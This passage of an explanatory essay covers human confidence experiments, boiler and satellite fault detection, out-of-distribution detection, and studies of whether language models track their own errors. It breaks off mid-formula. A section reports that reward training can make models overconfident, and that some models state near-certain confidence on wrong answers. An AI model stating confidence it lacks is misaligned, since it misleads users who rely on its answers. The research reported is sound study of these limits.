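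Experimenters can also create false confidence by making something easier to process. In research by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, people read a list of names while distracted. Later, they were more likely to think that an obscure name from the list belonged to someone famous. Fernández Velasco and Loev describe another experiment, in which people were more likely to believe statements in colours that stood out from the background, but only when the previous statements had been harder to read. This fits the idea that people respond to changes in ease rather than to ease itself.

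Moments of insight can similarly mislead people by making unrelated claims more convincing. In one experiment that Fernández Velasco and Loev describe, people solved anagrams while judging claims such as "people's core qualities are fixed". They rated a claim as truer when solving the anagram had given them an "aha" feeling. But the feeling can still be a useful guide to the puzzle that produced it. In another experiment, people gripped a measuring device harder during more intense insights, and a harder grip predicted that their solution was correct.

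Knowing about the problem helps only partly. Nussinson and Koriat (2008) asked people to judge how difficult anagrams would be for someone else. They underestimated the difficulty when they had already seen the solution. After the experimenters explained this bias, people corrected their ratings, but the bias returned when they had to make new judgments under time pressure.

These effects don't always appear. In *Conceptual fluency in inductive reasoning*, people processed some of the material more easily, but this made no significant difference to their judgments. They weren't asked how easy the material felt, so the results can't show whether they felt no difference or felt one and didn't use it.

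### Arousal and confidence

If the body helps produce metacognitive feelings, changing the state of the body should change the feelings. Researchers have studied this with drugs that alter arousal for hours. In *Unexpected arousal modulates the influence of sensory noise on confidence*, Allen, Frank and colleagues (2016) instead changed arousal for a few seconds at a time.

On each trial, a disgusted or neutral face appeared for about 17 milliseconds, and a neutral face immediately covered it. Participants then saw 1,000 dots moving roughly upwards, judged whether they were drifting left or right on average, and rated their confidence. The judgment was harder on trials where the dots' directions varied more. In a test afterwards, participants couldn't tell which hidden faces were emotional, but the disgusted faces had made their hearts beat faster and their pupils widen.

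Allen and colleagues analysed the judgments of 25 people. After neutral faces, people were more cautious about noisy dots than about clear ones, meaning they needed more evidence to report the same confidence. After disgusted faces, this difference disappeared because people became less cautious about noisy dots and more cautious about clear ones. The faces had no detectable effect on how well people judged the motion or on their M-ratio.

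Arousal therefore changed how much confidence people reported without making them noticeably better or worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. It may still have done some harm. People were worse at judging noisy dots, so their extra caution made sense, and the disgusted faces removed it. The M-ratio wouldn't show this loss because Allen and colleagues calculated it separately for clear and noisy dots.

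The experiment also gives little support to the idea that a pounding heart means doubt. In general, people's hearts beat faster when they were *more* confident, and the disgusted faces disrupted this relationship. Allen and colleagues caution that they didn't manipulate the heart directly, so the heart-rate changes may have been a by-product of arousal in the brain. The disgusted faces were also more unpleasant than the neutral ones, so the effects of arousal and valence are hard to separate.

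Fernández Velasco and Loev describe similar effects on memory. In one experiment, a vibration under the seat, too faint to notice, made people more likely to say they had seen an item before, whether or not they had. In another, people were more likely to call a face familiar if it appeared while their heart was contracting, when the brain receives the most feedback from it.

In all these experiments, the extra bodily signal was unrelated to the right answer, so it could only have distorted people's judgments. Bodily reactions to a person's own hesitation might be more informative.

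## How do machines detect abnormal inputs and faults?

Engineers build alarms that depend directly on whether something is wrong. They predict what a sensor should read when everything is normal, subtract the prediction from the actual reading, and raise an alarm if the difference, or residual, is too large. Chow and Willsky's *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* divides failure detection into the same two stages, generating residuals and making a decision. *Model-based fault-detection and diagnosis* describes systems that then alert an operator, systems that start a countermeasure automatically, and systems that also try to work out what has gone wrong.

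### Checking a reading against a prediction

Suppose the pressure gauge on a boiler should read 100, and normal readings vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2. The gauge reads 107. The residual is 7, or 3.5 standard deviations. Squaring this figure makes readings that are too high and too low count equally:

$$\left(\frac{107 - 100}{2}\right)^2 = 12.25$$

If normal readings follow a bell curve, the squared value exceeds 10.83 once in a thousand readings, according to a standard table of *χ2 distribution critical values*. Here it is 12.25, which is above that threshold, so the alarm goes off.

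The threshold sets the false-alarm rate, and one in a thousand readings may be too high. A gauge that takes a reading every second would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. The chance of detecting a fault depends on its size. A fault that adds 12 to every reading would set off the alarm more than 99% of the time. One that adds 7 would do so only about 58% of the time, because random variation often brings the reading back under the threshold, and one that adds 4 would do so about 10% of the time.

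Some faults leave no residual. If the prediction comes from a second gauge, and heat makes both gauges read 7 too high, they both show 107 instead of 100 and the residual is zero. The same thing happens if engineers build their model of the boiler from a faulty gauge's readings and then use the model to check that gauge. Similarly, the conflict monitor in the letter task couldn't detect a mistake that nothing else in the system contradicted.

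### Guarantees in satellite navigation

Aircraft that navigate by satellite use the same idea to check their position, through a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out where it is. With a fifth, it can check whether the signals agree, and with a sixth it can usually identify a faulty signal. Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011) defines integrity as the ability to give users timely warnings when they should not rely on the service.

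*Advanced RAIM*, a chapter on a newer version of the technique, explains the principle with two measurements of a position along a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. If one measurement is 0 and the other is 10, the best estimate is their average, 5. But the difference between them is about seven times its standard deviation, so at least one is almost certainly faulty. This comparison would not detect an identical error in both. With real satellites, the receiver calculates its position from all the signals, then recalculates it without each satellite or group that might be faulty. It raises an alarm if any of these new positions is too far from the original position.

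Regulators decide in advance how often the monitor may fail. For one kind of landing approach, an error is dangerous if it exceeds 35 metres vertically or 40 metres horizontally. The chance that such an error occurs and no alarm follows within six seconds must be at most two in ten million per approach. Regulators also limit false alarms, because they can interrupt an approach. The chance of losing the service for any reason must be at most eight in a million in any 15 seconds, and designers allot only part of that to false alarms.

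To check a design against the first limit, engineers add up the risk from every possible condition, including the one in which nothing is faulty:

$$\text{risk} = \sum_k p_k\, m_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of condition $k$, and $m_k$ is the probability that it leads to a dangerous error without an alarm. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 approaches and leads to a dangerous error without an alarm once in every 100 times it occurs. This fault contributes one in ten million to the risk, half of the total allowed. If the fault is really ten times as common, it contributes five times the total allowed, even though the monitor works as before.

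The guarantee therefore depends on knowing how often satellites fail. The original RAIM used fixed assumptions about GPS, whereas the *ARAIM milestone 2 report* describes a newer system that can receive updated fault rates from the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration compares the assumed values with actual performance, and its *2023 Q2 araim report v1.0* (2023) uses GPS data going back to 2008. But *Advanced RAIM* warns that past performance alone can't establish such low fault rates, so the system also relies on commitments from the satellite operators.

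Another assumption is that satellites run by different operators won't all fail together, which aviation planners consider too unlikely to account for. One operator's satellites can share a fault that makes their signals wrong but consistent with one another, as if the aircraft were somewhere else. Signals from another operator's satellites can expose such a fault. *Advanced RAIM* reports two shared faults in the Russian system GLONASS, one of which occurred when adjustments left its satellites using two different clock references.

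Testing these guarantees is difficult because dangerous failures should be so rare. *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) describes draft tests for a version limited to one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Checking this limit directly would take more than 300 million simulated hours. The draft tests simulate faults far more often than they really occur, which cuts the number of one-hour trials to about 380,000. A receiver passes if it fails at most 45 trials. The test has less than a 1% chance of failing a receiver that just meets the limit, or of passing one with twice the permitted risk.

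A navigation receiver's alarm is a good counterexample to the claim that reliable warnings require a bodily reaction or a conscious feeling. The receiver has no bodily reaction, and there is no reason to think it feels uneasy. The counterexample doesn't work for someone who counts any such alarm as affect.

However, the receiver's guarantee covers only the faults and limits that people have specified. For example, it doesn't require an alarm for an altitude error of 30 metres, because the limit is 35 metres. The *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1* raises the concern that large errors of this kind could go undetected.

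### Learning what is normal

Nobody can specify in advance what the next photograph from a self-driving car's camera should look like, so engineers train a program on normal examples and have it flag inputs that don't fit. This is called out-of-distribution detection. Guarantees are harder to give with this approach. Even in satellite navigation, *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors* (2025) notes that the chances of false alarms and missed faults are hard to limit without a clear statistical model of the errors.

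Some detectors estimate density, which is roughly how probable an input is, and flag improbable inputs. Others use reconstruction error. They compress an image into a short code, rebuild it from the code, and measure how much the copy differs from the original. A program that has learned to rebuild images of healthy lungs may poorly rebuild an image of a lung with a tumour. But if it has learned a very general way to compress images, it may rebuild the tumour well and fail to flag the image.

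A detector can also use a neural network that already classifies images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before choosing a label. The detector measures the distance from a new image's features $f$ to the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest familiar class:

$$d^2 = \min_c\,(f - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, individually and together. With one feature and one class, the calculation reduces to the one for the boiler, the squared residual divided by the variance. An even simpler detector ignores the features and flags an image if the network's highest label probability is low.

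Density estimates can fail to identify abnormal inputs, although they once seemed an especially promising approach. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model to estimate density on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of dogs, trucks, horses and other common objects. The model rated photographs of house numbers as *more* probable than its own training images. It needed an average of 2.389 bits per colour value to encode the house numbers, compared with 3.386 for the training images, and fewer bits mean a higher density. Two other types of model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the CIFAR-10 images as more probable.

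The result with house numbers is less surprising given that the most probable outcome may not be a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a trick. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that whether an input is out of place also depends on how probable it would be if it came from a different source. Even a perfectly accurate model of familiar images can't provide that second probability.

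### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can limit the false-alarm rate of almost any detector without assuming that its scores follow a bell curve. Suppose a factory sets aside 999 photographs of normal parts that its detector hasn't trained on, and the detector gives each one an anomaly score. A new photograph triggers an alarm only if at most nine of the 999 score at least as high. If the new part is normal and comes from the same production process, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

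This guarantee doesn't cover missed faults. A detector that gave every part a random score would also raise false alarms 1% of the time, but it would catch only 1% of the faulty parts.

Programmers more often use conformal prediction to turn a single answer into a set of possible answers. They run a classifier on, for example, 99 photographs of cats, dogs and foxes and record the probability it gives to each photograph's correct label. Suppose the tenth-lowest of these is 0.2. For a new photograph, the program lists every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier gives 0.55 to cat, 0.30 to dog and 0.15 to fox, the answer is "cat or dog". These sets include the correct label at least 90% of the time.

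That 90% is an average, so the method might be right 99% of the time on clear photographs and 60% on blurred ones. It also holds only if the new photographs come from the same source as the 99 earlier ones. If someone submits a photograph of an aeroplane, the answer is certain to be wrong, because it can contain only cats, dogs and foxes.

### The limits of learning from normal examples

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, under fairly general conditions, no detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar input. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. If all combinations are allowed, no method can meet this standard.

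Abnormal inputs are hard to detect partly because some of them resemble normal ones. Suppose a fruit sorter has trained only on lemons and must reject limes, some of which are yellow enough to pass for lemons. The best cutoff depends on how common those yellow limes are, which the sorter can't learn from lemons alone.

Detection can be impossible even when normal and abnormal inputs don't overlap. Any finite collection of lemons fits many possible boundaries around the category, and a fruit inside one boundary may fall outside another. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so the problem isn't just that thresholds are hard to choose. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

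Detection becomes possible if engineers know something about how abnormal inputs differ from normal ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a gap between the two is enough. Suppose every abnormal temperature is more than 2 degrees from every normal one. A detector that accepts a temperature only if it is within 2 degrees of a training example will never miss an abnormal one. It will raise false alarms at first, but fewer as its examples fill in the normal range. If engineers know the maximum width of the normal range, they can also calculate in advance how many examples the detector needs.

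These theorems concern what can be learned from the examples, so they would apply equally to a learner with feelings. An animal that inherits a dislike of bitter food has an advantage over a learner that starts with nothing, but that advantage is information about what tends to be poisonous, and engineers can give a machine information about danger too.

A machine can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs by training on examples of them, but those examples may not prepare it for other kinds of unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third category, "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third category, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

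### Recent results

Researchers test detectors by training a network on one collection of images, then checking whether the detector can pick out images mixed in from another. The results below use only unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones, which makes the test harder. "Confidence" means the probability the network assigns to its top label, and Scale is a method that rescales the network's internal activations. The CIFAR figures come from *AOE* (2026) and the ImageNet figures from *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

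| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | average of several sets | confidence | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | average of several sets | confidence | 0.80 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | SSB-hard | confidence | 0.72 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | SSB-hard | Scale | 0.77 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | NINCO | confidence | 0.80 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | NINCO | Scale | 0.85 |

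These signals are much better than chance, but a detector with an AUROC around 0.8 can still miss many cases. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks, using ImageNet for the familiar images, and set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of those images. On average, detectors based on the network's outputs, including its confidence, also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

More elaborate measurements don't always help. In *CORE* (2026), the distance formula above had an average AUROC of 0.66 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.78 for confidence and 0.82 for a simpler method based on the nearest training examples. Generative models have improved since the house-number result. *DUO* (2026) combines two signals from a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and reaches an average AUROC of 0.835 on similar-looking images.

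Detectors for programs that learn to act by trial and error also vary widely in performance. The best one in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) had an average AUROC of 0.87. Another seemed to do well mostly because its scores changed over time, even when nothing was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing, when normal and abnormal runs were compared at the same moments.

Many of these tests use networks that are small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones do better. But Li and colleagues found that even the largest network they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, didn't fully separate ImageNet from a similar collection. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart using the network's features. Even with this training, which a real detector wouldn't have, its AUROC was below 0.95. They treat this as a limit on any detector that uses those features,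 although a more flexible classifier might find differences the simple one missed.

### Unusual is not the same as wrong

An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily a problem. A medical program trained on scans from one hospital may give correct answers on scans from another, and people would prefer those answers to an alarm on every scan. Training a program to be cautious about unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on inputs it could otherwise handle. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones, such as noisy photographs, fell by more than 10%.

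The opposite case, where a familiar input leads to a wrong answer, is more worrying. The standard CIFAR-100 network in *AOE* labels about 77% of familiar test images correctly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would accept all of these test images, including the about 23% that the network mislabels.

The usual way of scoring detectors even penalises them for catching these errors, because it counts any flagged familiar image as a false alarm, including one the network has mislabelled. For this reason, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which tests 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of the same network, also reports separate scores for familiar images that the network labels correctly and incorrectly.

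Low confidence can reveal some errors on familiar images, but it also has other causes. A network may have low confidence in its label for an ordinary photograph of a desk because "keyboard" and "monitor" are both correct. Li and colleagues found that confidence and similar measures could barely distinguish familiar images with several correct labels from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

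A network can also be confident about something it has never seen. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so it gave them very similar features, and the distance formula scored an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. More photographs of the original three classes wouldn't necessarily fix this. Some detectors train several networks and flag inputs on which they disagree, but more familiar data can make the networks agree without teaching them anything about dogs.

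*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) shows how strongly training determines what a detector treats as normal. In a test on scanned documents, the researchers labelled memos as unfamiliar, although the detector had trained on memos. The AUROC was 0.326, meaning the detector rated a memo as more familiar than a document from the supposedly familiar group about two-thirds of the time. The detector was measuring familiarity correctly, but the test was designed wrongly.

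The same thing can happen with a real fault. If a pump is already leaking when engineers record its "normal" behaviour, the detector will treat the leak as normal and may raise an alarm when someone repairs it. Similarly, a language model could fail to flag a popular misconception that appears thousands of times in its training data.

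## Do language models carry a usable signal that they are wrong?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. These probabilities estimate which text is likely to come next, so a popular misconception can get a high probability. But a model trained on many consistent statements of a fact will usually give one answer most of the probability, while a model trained on few may spread it over several answers. A wide spread could therefore be a sign that the model's answer is wrong.

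A language model's token probabilities may signal that it is wrong. Researchers can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct, or ask the model how confident it is. Many companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities or activations, and asking every question ten times takes about ten times as much computation. Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get and the only one most users see.

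### Ten answers to one question

Token probabilities mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. A model that is sure of the answer may still split its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, avoids this by sorting answers into groups with the same meaning before measuring how spread out they are. In its simplest form,

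$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers with meaning $i$. Suppose a model answers the question ten times, and seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Then

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. The maximum for ten answers is about 2.30 nats, reached when all ten have different meanings.

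Now suppose another model answers "Sydney" all ten times. There is only one group, so the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$, the same as for ten answers of "Canberra". All ten answers come from the same model and can share the same error, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

Computing the entropy also requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used another language model to group short answers to trivia questions. If that model wrongly separates two ways of saying "Canberra", the entropy rises even though the answers agree.

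### Comparing the signals

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared several of these signals on multiple-choice questions. In four models that answered without reasoning in writing first, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence scored only 0.51 to 0.68. (If scores follow a bell curve, a signal with an AUROC of 0.70 that catches half of the errors will also flag about 23% of the right answers.)

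In Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, a probe that read the activations just after an answer scored about 0.66, roughly the same as Kumaran achieved by combining token probabilities with two kinds of stated confidence. There was no sign of a hidden record of which answers were right, though the activations may contain information that a simple probe can't read.

Token probabilities lose some of their advantage over stated confidence when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Stated confidence did better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two. The written reasoning may make the final answer almost inevitable, even if a much earlier step was dubious. The probability of the last token then reflects little of the uncertainty in the reasoning.

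### The dispute over metacognition

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models do not monitor themselves at all, writing that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely". In their view, a model that writes "I'm not sure" is continuing a pattern of language, not expressing an internal confidence signal. They add that people can withhold judgment, whereas a model must always predict the next token.

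They also think that language models lack emotion and motivation. If they are right, these models have neither affect nor self-monitoring, as someone who thinks warnings require affect would expect. But their paper is a theoretical argument and reports no experiment of its own.

The fact that language models predict text doesn't establish much, because "I don't know" is also text they can predict. The relevant question is whether a model's choice to write it depends on an internal estimate of confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, recorded its token probabilities, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to abstain.

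GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its earlier confidence had been low. An increase of 0.1 in confidence reduced its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. The question's difficulty, its wording and how easily a search could find relevant information were much weaker predictors.

Kumaran and colleagues then tried to change the model's confidence directly. In Gemma 3 27B, they computed the difference between the average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence trials, and added or subtracted it while the model answered new questions. Without either change, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. It abstained on 66.5% when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it.

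This swing is not conclusive, because the researchers sorted the trials by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The direction they found might therefore represent something like "pick an answer instead of option 5", which would explain why adding it reduced abstention. Kumaran avoided this problem in a later experiment with Gemma 4 by taking a direction related to stated confidence from activations that the model produced before anyone mentioned abstaining. Adding this direction also changed how often the model abstained.

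Stated confidence has an internal basis too. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 rate its confidence in answers to trivia questions. When they copied the model's activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer to the same place after a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying in the other direction raised the rating. Copying between two answers with similar confidence changed it much less, so these activations seem to encode confidence and not just the content of the answer.

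The line break comes before the request for a rating, and a model of this kind can't use text that comes later. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates an answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it when someone asks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that expressions of uncertainty are only patterns of language.

The language models in these experiments therefore do have an internal confidence signal. Someone could still argue that metacognition requires more, such as the ability to check a belief against the world. That dispute is partly about definitions. Liu and colleagues find that language model researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition and use the term for everything from estimating confidence to revising a draft.

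GPT-4o could clearly use its confidence to decide when to abstain, but its abstentions were not very selective. When it could abstain, its wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4% of the questions, but its right answers also fell, from 63.7% to 30.0%. Assuming the option to abstain didn't change its other answers, it withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and 53% of its right ones.

The instructions encouraged caution and suggested that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. That may explain why GPT-4o abstained so often, but not why it was so bad at choosing when to abstain. An outside program that set a threshold on the token probabilities should have done better. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for those probabilities. Even a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 could catch about 90% of the errors while withholding the same share of right answers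 as GPT-4o did, again assuming a bell curve.

### What stated confidence measures

Stated confidence may be a poor guide to errors partly because it reflects a model's willingness to give an answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran asked each model to answer a question and rate its confidence, then asked it separately whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The rating predicted this later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. Token probabilities predicted the two outcomes about equally well.

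This alone doesn't prove that the ratings contain anything besides a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its rating is low, the rating will predict abstention very well even if it predicts correctness poorly. So Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. In the models that didn't reason in writing, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median 0.49).

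The remainder seems to reflect the model's tendency to keep its answer. In Gemma 4, a probe could predict whether the model would keep its answer or abstain, with an AUROC of about 0.94, before the model was asked about abstaining. The probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

Models also lose information when they put their confidence into words. On one set of academic questions, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 for more than 98% of its answers. Ratings that vary so little can't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, even if the model's activations contain information that could.

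Even the text a model writes can contain clues that aren't reflected in its final judgment. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked models whether they could answer a question and saved the reasoning that led to each yes or no. They trained a simple classifier on features of the question and the reasoning, including how often words such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" appeared. On one academic test, the classifier predicted GPT-4o's success with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o's share of yes answers in 20 attempts. The classifier did better than the share of yes answers on three of the six tests.

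The comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and GPT-4o had no such feedback during the test. A hesitant phrase may be informative only to a system that has learned how often the answers that follow it are wrong.

### Knowing one's own weaknesses

A student may expect to fail an exam question because it is hard for everyone, or because she missed the lesson on that topic. The first judgment requires no knowledge of her own abilities. When a model makes the second kind without first trying the task, Moran and Whiting call it individuated metacognition. They looked for it in 20 models, using tests of general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

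They mainly compared models in pairs. If models can predict their own performance, one that predicts it can answer a question should do better on it than one that predicts it can't. They measured the correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance, which would be 0 if the two were unrelated. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Part of this small effect came from comparing strong models with weak ones. If a weak model always predicts failure and a strong one always predicts success, their confidence will correlate with their performance even though neither model's predictions depend on the question.

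When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every test except one set of mathematics problems. On that set, some models trained to reason solved the problem before answering whether they could solve it. Their answers reflected the result of an attempt, which the definition excludes.

The average prediction of the whole group was often better than a model's own prediction at forecasting whether that model would succeed. On general-knowledge questions, the group's average predicted Claude 3 Haiku's success with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3 Haiku's own repeated judgments. The models' predictions seem to reflect a shared, rough estimate of which questions are hard, and this estimate was most accurate on questions that nearly all or almost none of the models could answer.

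A signal of difficulty that models share can still be a useful warning, but it will miss a weakness that only one model has. When the signal is shared, confidence is also a bad way to choose between two models' answers, because the more confident model is hardly more likely to be right.

These findings are compatible with the evidence that models use internal confidence. Moran and Whiting asked for a yes or no before the model attempted the question, whereas the confidence Gemma 3 stores concerns an answer it has already given. Their definition is also stricter than a practical alarm needs. If a model tries a problem, gets stuck and reports that it can't solve it, that report is a useful warning even though it isn't based on advance knowledge of the model's abilities.

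### Measures borrowed from psychology

Some models use most of the available information when they rate their confidence in simple judgments. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 had M-ratios of about 0.65 to 0.90 when Servajean and Servajean tested them on 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task.

The M-ratio and AUROC sometimes ranked models in opposite orders. In one comparison, DeepSeek judged whether sentences were positive or negative, and Mistral judged whether sentences came from speech or writing. DeepSeek's confidence had a higher AUROC than Mistral's but a lower M-ratio. Its higher AUROC reflected greater skill at its task rather than better use of the available information.

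Servajean and Servajean also told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. In most cases, the models then needed stronger evidence before giving that answer. No people did these tasks, so the results can't show whether the models judge their own answers better or worse than people do.

Experiments in which people or animals make a simple visual choice offer a closer comparison. As the choice gets easier, they become more confident in their correct choices and less confident in their wrong ones. Plotted on a graph, the two lines form part of an X. The falling line makes sense if confidence reflects the strength of the evidence behind the choice. When the evidence clearly favours one side, random noise rarely pushes someone to the other side, and when it does, it is usually only just over the boundary.

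Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in four models that can process images. In one task, a model had to choose the patch with the higher contrast. The researchers measured confidence as the difference between the scores the model gave its two possible answers. These models give identical scores to identical images, so the researchers varied details irrelevant to the right answer as the equivalent of noise.

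The X appeared in the contrast task, where Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, had a slope of +8.08 when it was right and −1.11 when it was wrong. Among images of similar difficulty, it was also more likely to be right when the difference between its scores was larger. When the models could abstain, they withheld their doubtful answers almost as well as possible, and nearly all the answers they gave were right.

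The same measure therefore behaves similarly in people and in a system with no body, so this pattern in human confidence isn't evidence that a bodily reaction produces it. In more complex visual reasoning, however, the X disappeared, although larger differences between the scores still went with right answers. Kumaran and colleagues don't claim that models and brains produce the pattern by the same mechanism.

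### How training distorts and improves confidence

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In one common method, the model receives a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Moran and Whiting argue that this encourages overconfidence. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, and any guess that might be right scores better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and abstaining would be better.

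This is a plausible explanation, but Moran and Whiting didn't measure confidence before and after such training. The overconfidence itself is easy to find. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide the scores behind GPT-4o's probabilities by 4.1 to make the probabilities match its accuracy. On a question with two options, this would turn 98% confidence into about 72%. Such a correction makes the probabilities more accurate but leaves their order almost unchanged, so it does little to help separate right answers from wrong ones.

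Further training can improve both. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini each training question several times and recorded what share of its answers agreed. They then found how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state roughly that figure as its confidence. The table shows the results for a version trained on three sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

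| Test questions | Covered in training? | AUROC before → after | Calibration error before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| academic subjects | yes | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.04 |
| school mathematics | yes | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.06 |
| trivia | yes | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.08 |
| medicine | no | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.23 → 0.18 |
| law | no | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.20 |
| common misconceptions | no | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.18 |

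The test questions were new to the model, even in the subjects it had trained on. Training barely changed how many it answered correctly, so the improvement in AUROC didn't come from greater knowledge. The gains were much smaller in unfamiliar subjects, and calibration got worse on common misconceptions. The model may have learned to treat agreement among its own answers as a sign of truth, which is unreliable when it has absorbed a popular mistake.

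The improvement also didn't carry over to a closely related skill. A model trained to state its confidence as a number didn't get better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice didn't improve the stated confidence. If both skills relied on the same internal estimate, improving one should have helped the other.

Training on both together worked better for GPT-4.1-mini, raising its AUROC to 0.79 in medicine and 0.66 in law. Llama 3.1 70B also gave better numbers after joint training, but did worse at the comparisons than a version trained only on them. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the two skills are separate routines that training can partly combine.

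### Confident, consistent errors

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They tested ten fairly small open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the correct option. The average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Some of this gain may come from a change of method, since the untrained models stated their predictions in words, while the researchers read the trained models' predictions from a probe.

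The high correlation concealed a problem. A model can be consistent without being accurate, and Yax and colleagues measured consistency with a version of the entropy formula:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

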